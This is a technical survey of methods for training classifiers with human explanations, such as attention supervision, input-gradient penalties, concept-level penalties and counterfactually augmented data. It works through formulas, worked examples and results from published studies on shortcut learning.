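By 2021 most text classifiers started from a transformer such as BERT, a network already trained on a large amount of general text. Each layer of BERT has twelve sets of attention weights, called heads. BERT classifies a text using the vector of a marker placed at the beginning, so the marker's attention in the last layer is a natural target for supervision.

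In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) applied this idea to pairs of sentences. Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Networks can often take a shortcut and guess the answer from the hypothesis alone.

One premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", and its hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". An annotator explained the contradiction by writing "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". The program marks the words of the two sentences that also occur in this free-text rationale, ignoring common words such as "a". That leaves "dog" twice, "swims" and "sleeping", and each gets a target weight dᵢ of ¼. The loss is

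L = L_NLI + (λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

where L_NLI is the ordinary classification loss, H is the number of supervised heads and aₕᵢ is the attention that head h gives to word i. This is an explanation penalty with attention as the attribution map. A head that puts all its weight on a full stop adds 1 + 4 × (¼)² = 1.25 to the inner sum, and a head that divides it equally among the four marked words adds nothing.

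Supervising three heads worked better than supervising all twelve, perhaps because heads have different functions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 training runs on about 550,000 sentence pairs.

| Test set | BERT | BERT with supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as the training data) | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| SNLI-hard (pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong) | 79.4 | 80.2 |
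| MNLI (a different collection) | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| HANS (pairs that defeat simple rules about syntax) | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| ANLI (pairs written to be difficult) | 31.8 | 31.4 |

The gains are small, though larger on the harder and unfamiliar pairs, except on ANLI, where both versions do no better than guessing among three labels. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights within each sentence, accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.5%, below that of unsupervised BERT, so the improvement depended on which words the annotators had chosen. Supervising all twelve heads also reduced the neglect of the premise, raising the share of attention on it and the separator after it from 23% to 51%. With DeBERTa, a stronger transformer, the gain on SNLI shrank to 0.1 points.

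### ERASER and its two tests

Researchers had been using different datasets and measures, which made these methods hard to compare. ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, put seven datasets with human highlights into one format. The last column of the table shows how well annotators agreed on what to highlight, measured by Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks.

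| Dataset | Task | Tokens per text | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Find a treatment's effect in a trial report | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Tell positive reviews from negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Check a claim against a source | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Judge answers that depend on several sentences | 303 | 0.73 |
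| CoS-E | Answer multiple-choice common-sense questions | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 16 | 0.74 |

Besides agreement with human highlights, ERASER has two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its chosen label given the full text x, and r the words that the model offers as its rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

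Suppose a model is 90% confident that the review from the first section is negative, and its rationale is "extraordinarily horrendous". If confidence drops to 35% without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If the two words alone give 85%, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If the rationale were "film" instead, deleting it might leave confidence at 89% and showing it alone might give 50%. Comprehensiveness would be 0.01 and sufficiency 0.40. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over rationales made up of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

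Attention did poorly on comprehensiveness, which measures how much a model's confidence falls when the chosen words are deleted. On MultiRC, deleting the words with the most attention lowered confidence by 0.036 on average, compared with 0.029 for random words and 0.213 for words chosen by LIME, a method that repeatedly alters the input and records how the output changes. These networks had learned their attention without highlights, but the result suggests that moving attention onto the words people highlight may not change what determines the output.

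The benchmark's tests of select-then-predict models gave little reason to expect higher accuracy either. On e-SNLI, training the selector on human highlights raised its agreement with them from an F-score of 0.38 to 0.69, but the task score rose only from 0.90 to 0.92. On film reviews, both scores fell slightly.

### Why a closer match may not raise accuracy

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, looked for the reason in the highlights themselves. They first gave a trained BERT only the highlighted text. On MultiRC this raised accuracy from 68.1% to 73.9%, so the highlights contained something the network had missed. But accuracy fell from 90.2% to 89.4% on FEVER and from 89.7% to 73.9% on e-SNLI.

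The test is imperfect because BERT had not been trained on text with most of the words missing. So Carton and colleagues also trained a version on both full texts and highlights alone. Accuracy from highlights rose on all three datasets and came close to 100% on e-SNLI, probably because of label leakage. The e-SNLI annotators could mark words only in the hypothesis when the label was "neutral", but had to mark both sentences for a contradiction, so the position of the marks reveals the label. The true potential of the highlights probably lies between the results of the two tests, which makes it large for MultiRC, small for FEVER and unclear for e-SNLI.

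Next they removed words from the MultiRC highlights or added irrelevant ones. The advantage over the full text disappeared once about 40% of the highlighted words were gone, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. The usual training loss penalizes both kinds of mistake equally. For example, suppose a human highlight has 50 words, about the average for MultiRC. A selector that misses 20 of them and adds nothing gets the same penalty as one that finds all 50 but adds 20 others, although the first has lost most of the benefit and the second has kept much of it. A selector that finds all 50 and adds 25 would match the human highlight less closely than the first, but would probably still support better predictions.

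Some highlights also lack the information a model needs. For 26% of the MultiRC examples, BERT answered incorrectly when given only the highlight. The published percentages imply that replacing the full text with the highlight corrected about 13% of all answers and turned about 7% from right to wrong. One FEVER claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator highlighted the companies' agreement to finance films together but left out the sentence naming Legendary's owner, the Wanda Group.

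The starting point for the new methods was a select-then-predict model with the loss

L = L_p(y, ŷ) + (λ/n) Σᵢ L_p(αᵢ, α̂ᵢ)

where y is the label, αᵢ is 1 if the annotator highlighted word i, hats denote the model's predictions, n is the number of words and L_p is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. Carton and colleagues made four changes:

- They multiplied the penalty for each highlighted word by up to five, so that leaving out evidence costs more than including something irrelevant.
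- They had the selector keep or drop whole sentences, using the average score of the words in each.
- They stopped hiding the unselected words. The classifier sees the full text, and the program adds one vector to words the selector considers important and another to the rest.
- They switched off the highlight term for any example in which the classifier could not get the right label from the human highlight alone.

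| Accuracy (%) | BERT | Usual highlight supervision | Best revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

The usual supervision made BERT worse on two of the three datasets. The best MultiRC model, which combined the first three changes, gained 3.1 points over plain BERT. Its selector found 78% of the highlighted words, up from 53%. The improvement on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. For MultiRC and FEVER, the best model was chosen from 72 trained variants, so the search may account for some of the gains.

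The fourth change, ignoring unhelpful highlights, had no effect or lowered accuracy, possibly because it left fewer highlights to learn from. The third change lets the classifier see the whole text, so it can again use words outside its stated rationale. The best models on all three datasets included this change, so they lacked the guarantee that makes select-then-predict attractive.

### Do people prefer the resulting explanations?

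In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), Strout, Zhang and Mooney asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare explanations from the rationale-augmented convolutional network and its counterpart that learned attention from labels alone. Each worker saw two copies of a film review with its classification. In one copy, the highlighted sentences were the three that the first network weighted most heavily, and in the other they were the second network's top three. At least two workers had to agree on which set better supported the classification.

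The workers preferred the sentences chosen by the network trained on rationales for 43% of the 166 reviews and those chosen by the other network for 20%, and judged the two equal for 36%. The network trained without rationales often chose sentences about the plot, but workers still preferred its choices to random sentences for 57% of reviews and the random ones for 16%.

Both networks had classified all 166 reviews correctly. On reviews that both got wrong, Strout and colleagues noticed that the rationale-trained network tended to pick sentences supporting the wrong label, while the other network more often picked sentences supporting the right one. They had too few cases to be sure. If the pattern holds, users would find it harder to spot the mistakes of the network with the more convincing explanations.

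*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) compares training on human highlights with two methods that don't need them, a penalty that concentrates attention on fewer words and a heuristic that chooses the words automatically. All three made attention more plausible to some degree, but some instructions to the human annotators may have made classification worse.

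### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the broadest comparison, Kamp and colleagues added an attention penalty to four small transformers and tested them on 14 versions of six tasks. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 combinations. The penalty helped most clearly when BERT had to recognize arguments on topics absent from its training data, raising its F-score by 14%. On familiar topics BERT gained 1%, and the two models that read only from left to right did not benefit on either kind of topic.

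They also computed ERASER's sufficiency score for the human highlights, expecting highlights that were enough for a confident prediction to be the most useful in training. The score did not predict which tasks would benefit. In a hate speech dataset with several annotators per text, marking every word that any annotator had highlighted mostly worked better than marking only the words that all of them had highlighted. This agrees with Carton and colleagues' finding that omissions do more harm than extra words.

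Researchers are still applying attention supervision to new problems. *X-MuTeST* (2026) uses it to detect hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English, training first on human highlights and then on targets that a model generates. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) uses it to train a system that retrieves documents for a language model to favour passages containing evidence over those merely on the same topic. Their losses, −Σ Rᵢ log aᵢ and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from highlight to attention, differ only in scaling and a constant if the highlight's weight is spread evenly over its words.

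Small select-then-predict models can also learn from a larger model instead of from human annotators. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, point out that the selector depends on the classifier to learn which words matter, while the classifier can learn only from the words the selector passes on. Because small networks have particular trouble with this, they trained them to imitate a larger select-then-predict model, adding a penalty when the small model's selections or predicted labels differed from the larger one's.

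On film reviews, with about 10% of the words selected, a small model's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.2% when it learned from a larger model. The same small model reached 87.7% when it read entire reviews without learning from the larger one. On a set of small photographs, with about 15% of each image selected, the smallest model improved from 79.7% to 93.6%. The small models copied the larger model's predictions as well as its selections, so these figures do not show how much the selections contributed.

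Dai and Goebel object to judging selectors by their agreement with people. If a model diagnoses cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report, a selector that picks out the name reveals a fault in the training data but would score badly against a doctor's highlights. They prefer to measure accuracy for a given amount of selected text. However, the hospital's name is a shortcut, so selecting it would score well on that measure in an ordinary test.

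## How can a network be penalised for relying on the wrong evidence?

A doctor who finds a network relying on the hospital's name can mark the name as something to ignore, the reverse of a highlight. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such marks into an explanation penalty based on the input gradient. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. If the gradient is large where the hospital's name appears, the name affects the diagnosis.

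### From a mark to a loss

Let ŷₖ be the probability that the network gives to class k, and let yₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The annotator's marks form a mask A, in which A_d is 1 if input number d should not matter and 0 otherwise. The loss for one example is

−Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ Σ_d [A_d · ∂/∂x_d (Σₖ log ŷₖ)]²

and training adds this up over all examples, together with the usual penalty on large weights. The first term is the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct label. The second term takes the gradient in the marked places and squares it, so that positive and negative influences both count. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. An example that nobody has annotated has a mask of zeros and contributes only the first term.

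Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients on input marked as irrelevant, rather than rewarding large gradients on relevant evidence, for two reasons. When a network is already sure of its answer, a small change in even the best evidence should barely affect the output, so a small gradient there is not a fault. Also, nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on relevant evidence should be, whereas on irrelevant input it should be zero. They penalised reliance on the marked parts rather than deleting them because people's marks may be imprecise.

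A classifier with two features shows what the penalty does. Suppose x₁ is real evidence, x₂ is a shortcut, and the probability of the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)). The sum of the log-probabilities is log p + log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to x₂ is (1 − p)w₂ − pw₂, or (1 − 2p)w₂, so the penalty is

λ[(1 − 2p)w₂]²

For a positive example in which both features equal 1, weights of 0.2 and 2 give p = 0.9 and a penalty of λ(−0.8 × 2)² = 2.56λ. Weights of 2.2 and 0 also give p = 0.9, but the penalty is zero. Both pairs fit the label equally well, so the penalty makes the total loss lower for the pair that puts no weight on the shortcut.

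At p = 0.5 the penalty is zero whatever the value of w₂, even though a small change in x₂ could flip the decision there. But the cross-entropy pushes most training examples away from 0.5. Ross and colleagues also tried using only the log-probability of the predicted class, which worked about as well but was slightly less stable. In the example, the penalty would then be just 0.04λ at p = 0.9, and the gradient of the log-probability with respect to x₂ would jump from −1 to 1 as p crosses 0.5.

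### Grey squares, flowers and corner pixels

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. For Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images the shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so every 7 has a square of shade 80. In the test images the shades are random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same network reaches 96% on ordinary MNIST, and it reached the same accuracy on Decoy MNIST when the squares were marked as irrelevant.

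Iris-Cancer joins two unrelated datasets. Each of its 100 examples combines 30 measurements of a breast tumour with four measurements of an iris flower, and the species of iris corresponds to the tumour's class. Average accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they marked those four features as irrelevant during training, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test data included them.

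In both datasets the researchers had inserted the shortcut themselves, so their masks were perfect. A third experiment tested how many masks the method needs. Its images were grids of 25 coloured pixels. Two rules separated the classes equally well: the four corners share a colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it learn the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images at first, but 50, about 0.2% of the dataset, were enough when every training batch included some of them.

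On the same images, masks could partly replace labels. With everything except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. But marking only the corners as irrelevant, which rules out the easy solution without helping the network find the harder one, lowered accuracy when examples were scarce.

### How strong should the penalty be?

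A researcher would normally try several values of λ and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, which are examples held back from training. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut, because validation images whose grey squares reveal the digit would lead the researcher to choose a λ of zero.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal in size. On their data this gave the highest test accuracy, and a λ ten times too large or too small made little difference. Most of their experiments used λ = 1,000. If λ is much too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than guessing. In the two-feature formula, for example, the network can remove the penalty completely by giving every example even odds.

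In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared ways of correcting image classifiers when data are scarce and there is a strong shortcut. Methods based on explanations generally did better, and the most consistent one adds altered images to the training data. But the validation sets contained too few examples where the shortcut fails to choose settings reliably. Many of the methods also required information about which training images contained the shortcut, and software for detecting this worked poorly with complex features and very small groups.

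### Looking for other explanations without annotations

Sometimes nobody knows what the shortcut is. For this case, Ross and colleagues use the penalty to produce several networks that rely on different evidence:

1. Train a network without a penalty and compute its input gradients on the training data.
2. In each example, mark as irrelevant every feature whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one.
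3. Train another network with these marks, add its largest gradients to the mask, and repeat.

The search ends when accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing. A person who knows the subject then examines the networks and chooses one, which means judging a few networks instead of thousands of examples.

On the coloured grids, the first network used the corner rule and the second used the top row. The third had no rule left and did no better than chance. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied on the flower measurements, and later ones had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover normal accuracy, but by the last round some networks had started using the grey squares again.

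### The slope between training examples

The penalty controls the gradient only at the training examples. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, illustrate the problem with points on a plane, where only the horizontal position should determine the class. Their network learned a boundary that was vertical near each training point, as the penalty is meant to ensure, but curved in between, so a larger change in vertical position could still change the class. A strong penalty on the network's weights straightened the boundary, but it might make the network too simple for its real task. For a simpler kind of model, the researchers proved that the gradient penalty needs such smoothing to work away from the training points.

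They proposed perturbation training as an alternative. For each image, a program searches for the change to the irrelevant region that raises the loss most, and the network also trains on the changed image with its original label. The table gives the network's percentage accuracy on the group of test images it classified worst. In this version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy fills half of the image. The leaf test is to detect plant disease in images with the background replaced, and the skin test is to detect cancer.

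| Training | Decoy MNIST variant | Leaves | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Perturbation training | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty helped on all three tasks, but not as much as perturbation training. On the decoy images, the two together were far better than either alone. Heo and colleagues measured the gradients to find out why. The penalty had reduced the gradient on the decoy almost to zero, but it had also reduced the gradient on the digit, so the decoy's gradient was still about a quarter as large as the digit's. A method closely related to perturbation training made the decoy's gradient much smaller relative to the digit's, but still left it considerable. When half the image is irrelevant, a search can't cover all the ways of changing it.

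Later penalties mostly keep the two-part loss and change what the second part measures.

### Ranking the regions of a picture

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, found a way to use marks of relevant evidence without specifying how large the gradients should be. They worked on visual question answering, in which a network answers a question about a picture. Such networks often answer from the question alone, for example calling bananas yellow when the picture shows green ones.

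In an earlier study, people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer a question about it. The sharpened parts give each region a human importance between 0 and 1. The network's importance for a region is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features, summed over the features. These values have no fixed scale, so HINT compares only how the network and people rank the regions. For every pair of regions that the network ranks differently from people, the loss grows by the difference between the network's two values.

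Suppose three regions have human scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the network's gradients for them are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The first region should have the largest gradient but has the smallest, so its pairs with the second and third regions add their gradient differences, 0.4 and 0.2, to the loss. The second and third regions are in the right order and add nothing. The total loss is 0.6, and it would be zero if the gradients had the same order as the human scores, whatever their sizes.

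The main test was VQA-CP, a dataset in which the most common answers change between training and testing. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to questions about sports in training, and "volleyball" in testing. With human maps for about 6% of the training data, HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%, though other researchers later obtained similar gains using random regions instead of the human maps. Most of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%. Accuracy fell slightly on questions that ask for a number, from 12.0% to 10.6%. Overall accuracy on an ordinary test set rose by half a point.

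When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights, accuracy stayed at 39.4%. They attribute this to attention coming early in the calculation, so that later layers need not use what it selects. The gradient passes through every layer, so changing it changes how the whole network uses a region. They also hid regions one at a time and measured the change in the answer's score. This change had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and 0.10 with attention. These results support the suspicion raised in the ERASER paper that supervising attention may not change the evidence a prediction relies on.

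### Groups of pixels

A single pixel shows a colour but not a shape. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) therefore penalised the contribution of groups of features, using a method called contextual decomposition. It divides the network's output into two parts, β for what a chosen group contributes and γ for everything else, and carries this division through the network layer by layer. The penalty is

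λ Σ_S |β(x_S) − target_S|

where S runs over the chosen groups. The target for an irrelevant group is zero.

Their most realistic task was to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones do. A program found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to mark them by hand. On test images without patches, the ordinary network had an F-score of 0.56 and the network with the new penalty had 0.61. Leaving out all training images with patches gave 0.59, so the penalty did slightly better.

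The input-gradient penalty scored only 0.46 here, but Rieger and colleagues couldn't tune it properly because it needed too much memory. Training with this penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed, while contextual decomposition adds only a small constant amount. Heo and colleagues later found little difference between the two penalties when they used skin images from the same source with a different network.

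The difference is clearer when the shortcut and the evidence occupy the same pixels. In ColorMNIST, every digit has its own colour in the training images, and the colours are inverted in the test images. A mask cannot separate the colour of a 7 from its shape. Rieger and colleagues therefore penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry only colour, but not those of groups of pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the input-gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Guessing would score 10%, so the penalty reduced the network's reliance on colour but did not eliminate it. On Decoy MNIST, where the squares are separate from the digits, both penalties raised accuracy from 60% to at least 97%.

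The same penalty works on text. Rieger and colleagues inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, then tested on reviews without this pattern. Penalising the contributions of the inserted words raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4%.

### A biologist corrects a network

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, addressed an accidental shortcut. They trained networks to recognise a fungal disease in small discs cut from sugar beet leaves. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths beyond visible light, and achieved 99% accuracy. Its attribution maps showed that it recognised diseased samples from the agar, the jelly the discs lay on. The agar reflected light differently under infected leaves.

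A biologist judged that the background is never a valid reason for a prediction, and the researchers used this one judgement to make a mask for every image. They applied the gradient penalty to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer still preserves the layout of the image, but its values represent larger visual features.

With the penalty, accuracy on the original kind of images fell to 95%. Some drop is expected when a network loses a useful shortcut, and choosing between the networks by validation accuracy would have meant keeping the wrong one. There were no images without the shortcut, so the researchers replaced the background in the test images with a uniform average colour. When they averaged over whole images, the original network scored 50% and the penalised one 82%. When they averaged over the background alone, the scores were 81% and 87%. The measured benefit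 therefore depends heavily on how the shortcut is removed from the test images.

Another network, trained on ordinary colour photographs, kept using the background to some extent under every setting the researchers tried. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the photographs don't capture. A penalty on bad evidence helps only if the input also contains good evidence that the network can learn to use.

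### Concepts instead of pixels

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) built CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-generated scenes in which marking regions is not enough to correct a network. A scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in all the training and validation images of this class, but it can be any colour in the test images. Marking the cube doesn't tell the network to use its shape rather than its colour.

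An ordinary image network reached 99.6% accuracy on the validation images but 70.3% on the test images. Penalising attribution maps that differed from masks of the relevant objects made the maps concentrate on the right objects, but raised test accuracy only to 70.8%. On a larger version of the dataset with seven classes, the same penalty raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, so marking regions can still help when some of the shortcuts involve irrelevant objects or positions.

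Their alternative uses two modules. The first converts the picture into a table of each object's size, shape, colour, material and position, and the second classifies the scene from that table. The penalty compares the second module's attribution for each table entry with the true class rule, so a person can object to "grey" without objecting to "cube". On the three-class data, the two-module design alone raised test accuracy from 70.3% to 81.7%, and adding the penalty raised it to 91.3%. A drawback is that the first module was trained on scenes with labels for every object's attributes.

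A single rule from a person can correct thousands of examples, but it can also have unintended effects. Stammer and colleagues also tried one rule for all scenes, that grey should never matter. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally large, so the other two must have lost an average of about 13 points each.

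### Directions inside the network

The two-module design requires a list of concepts in advance. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, penalise a concept inside an ordinary network. One of the network's layers represents each image x as a list of numbers, a(x). Given some images that contain the unwanted feature (t = 1) and some that do not (t = 0), a program calculates the direction in which their lists differ:

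h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

where the bars denote averages. The penalty is the square of the output's gradient along this direction:

(∇ₐf · h)²

For example, let h be (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient is (2, 1), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and the penalty is 4. If the gradient is (0.8, −0.6), the dot product and the penalty are both zero, so the network can still use that direction. During this stage the researchers keep the layers up to and including the chosen one fixed, because changing them would make h out of date.

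To penalise an internal direction, an annotator only has to state whether each image contains the feature, without marking where it is. Dreyer and colleagues tested this penalty on two shortcuts that cover the whole image. They brightened X-rays of hands for one class, and hid a message in the least significant digits of the pixel values in skin images. The penalty on the internal direction reduced the use of the shortcut more reliably than the input-gradient penalty, under which the network's attribution moved to arbitrary features.

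The method depends on finding the right direction, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) also emphasises. The usual approach is to train a linear classifier, such as an SVM, to separate images with and without the feature, and to use its weights as h. But the direction that best separates the two groups doesn't necessarily lead from one to the other. In controlled tests, Dreyer and colleagues knew the true direction because they could add the feature to an image and observe the change. The overall cosine similarity to the true direction was above 0.9 for the formula given here and below 0.6 for the linear classifiers.

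### Targets from physics

A theory that predicts which parts of the input matter can replace the annotator. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a fatigue crack from measurements of how a metal sheet deforms. An earlier network had relied on the path behind the tip, where the measurements often contain errors. They used Williams's formula for the stress around a crack tip to calculate a target for each measurement, equal to 1 where the stress exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere.

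The loss is the segmentation error plus λ times one minus the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the target. Unlike the loss used by Ross and colleagues, it rewards attribution in the relevant region. The network trained for 30 rounds without the penalty, so that it had meaningful attribution maps to correct, and then for 370 rounds with λ = 2. Values of λ between about 0.5 and 3 worked, but larger ones damaged the network within a few rounds, and it rarely recovered.

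They also trained ten networks for each of a graded version of the stress target and two deliberately misleading targets. Segmentation loss is lower when the predicted area overlaps more with the true one. Reliability is the percentage of measurements for which the network predicts exactly one connected area. They measured it on a specimen with a different shape and load.

| Target for the attribution map | Segmentation loss | Reliability (%) |
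|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 86 |
| Stress field, 0 or 1 | 0.67 | 94 |
| Stress field, graded | 0.67 | 67 |
| One irrelevant corner | 0.70 | 78 |
| Two irrelevant corners | 0.72 | 85 |

The physical targets improved segmentation significantly compared with no target and with the misleading targets. The evidence for better performance on the new specimen is weaker. The graded target had the lowest reliability, although it came from the same physics, and its results varied greatly between networks. Reliability also doesn't measure whether the predicted tip is in the right place, because the new specimen had no labels. The misleading targets did no harm to segmentation. Talies and colleagues' explanation is that these targets also moved attribution away from the error-prone crack path.

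Other recent work disagrees about whether people need to provide the masks. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a second network alongside the classifier to generate them, and reports better accuracy than earlier methods on both familiar and unfamiliar data. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) combines an explanation penalty with training on inputs altered to fool the network. Human guidance still helped, at least for this method. Replacing its usual guide maps with human ones raised accuracy from 46.6% to 56.8% on one collection of unfamiliar photographs and from 39.0% to 45.4% on another.

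## Can rationales be used to edit the training examples?

Researchers can use the same masks to edit the training examples, without adding an explanation penalty. If the shade of a corner square should not affect the answer, a program can copy the image, give the square a random shade and keep the label. The network then trains on both versions. If it relies on the square, it will get some of the copies wrong, and ordinary training will correct it.

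### Randomising what should not matter

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, made this part of an exchange between a user and a program, which they call explanatory interactive learning:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example, typically one it is unsure about, and predicts the label.
2. It shows the user the prediction and the parts of the input that influenced it most, as estimated by LIME.
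3. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the reasons are not, the user marks the parts that should not have mattered.
4. For each marked part, the program adds a few copies of the example in which that part is different and the label is the same. Then it trains again.

For example, a classifier correctly labels the review "A dull horror film with a clumsy script" negative, but LIME shows that "horror" contributed to the prediction. The user marks the word as irrelevant, and the program adds "A dull war film with a clumsy script" and "A dull crime film with a clumsy script" to the training set, both labelled negative. In an SVM, the examples that determine the weights have scores that differ only in sign. If both copies are among them, "war" and "crime" must have equal weights, so swapping one for the other can't change the prediction.

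Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 small pictures of clothing, with the same kind of corner patch as in Decoy MNIST. A network trained without corrections classified 48% of the test images correctly. One copy per image raised this to 82%, and with more copies the network scored higher than the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, which reached 85%. More copies probably help because the original images stay in the training set. With one copy per image, the patch still reveals the class in half of the training images, and with five copies it does so in only a sixth. A program made the corrections for every image, so they were perfect.

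A real user has to notice a model's wrong reason before correcting it. In a small study, 17 students watched a program learn to classify tiny images. They saw the same predictions each time, but with different explanations or none. When they saw only the predictions, 35% believed the program had learned the correct rule. When they also saw explanations that came to match the rule, 65% believed so, and when the explanations never matched it, 12% did.

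### Changing only what matters

With these copies, a user can object to "horror" but cannot indicate that "clumsy" deserved more weight. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead asked workers to revise a review so that the other label applied, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The horror review might become "A gripping horror film with a clever script", labelled positive. The originals and revisions together are called counterfactually augmented data. A contrast example only has evidence removed, whereas a revision is a complete review with its own label, so any classifier can train on it.

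The revision also weakens the shortcut without anyone having to identify it. Suppose 30 of 40 horror reviews are negative. If people reverse the sentiment of all 40 but leave the word "horror" in place, the originals and revisions together contain it in 40 negative and 40 positive reviews, so it no longer predicts the label. In the real data, a linear classifier trained on the original reviews gave "horror" one of its strongest negative weights and "romantic" a positive weight. Training on both versions removed these associations.

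The workers, recruited on Mechanical Turk, spent about five minutes on each review and earned 65 cents for it. Some replaced adjectives, while others put words in sarcastic quotation marks or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. When two people revised the same review, their changes overlapped by only about 26% on average, so there is usually more than one way to reverse a review's verdict.

The table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on about 1,700 originals and their revisions. All figures are percentages of test texts classified correctly.

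| Test texts | SVM, originals | SVM, with revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Revised film reviews | 54.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter messages | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The largest gains are on the revised film reviews, but those reviews came from the same editing process as the training data, so the last three rows are better evidence. Across these three sources and five types of classifier, revisions improved accuracy in 14 of 15 cases.

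### Why the revisions help

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, looked for the reason in a regression with two features. Let x₁ be the opinion expressed in a review and x₂ its genre. Only x₁ affects the label y, but a hidden factor z influences both features:

x₁ = z + u₁,  x₂ = z + u₂,  y = x₁ + u₃

where z and the u's are independent and have variance 1. A learner that observes x₁ exactly gives it a weight of 1 and gives the genre 0. If the learner sees x₁ only through additional noise of variance 1, the best weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because the genre now helps to recover what the noise has hidden. The researchers argue that a network trained on limited text is in a similar position, since it represents opinions imperfectly. An editor changes x₁ without regard to z. This breaks the link between genre and opinion, and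 the weight on genre returns to zero despite the noise.

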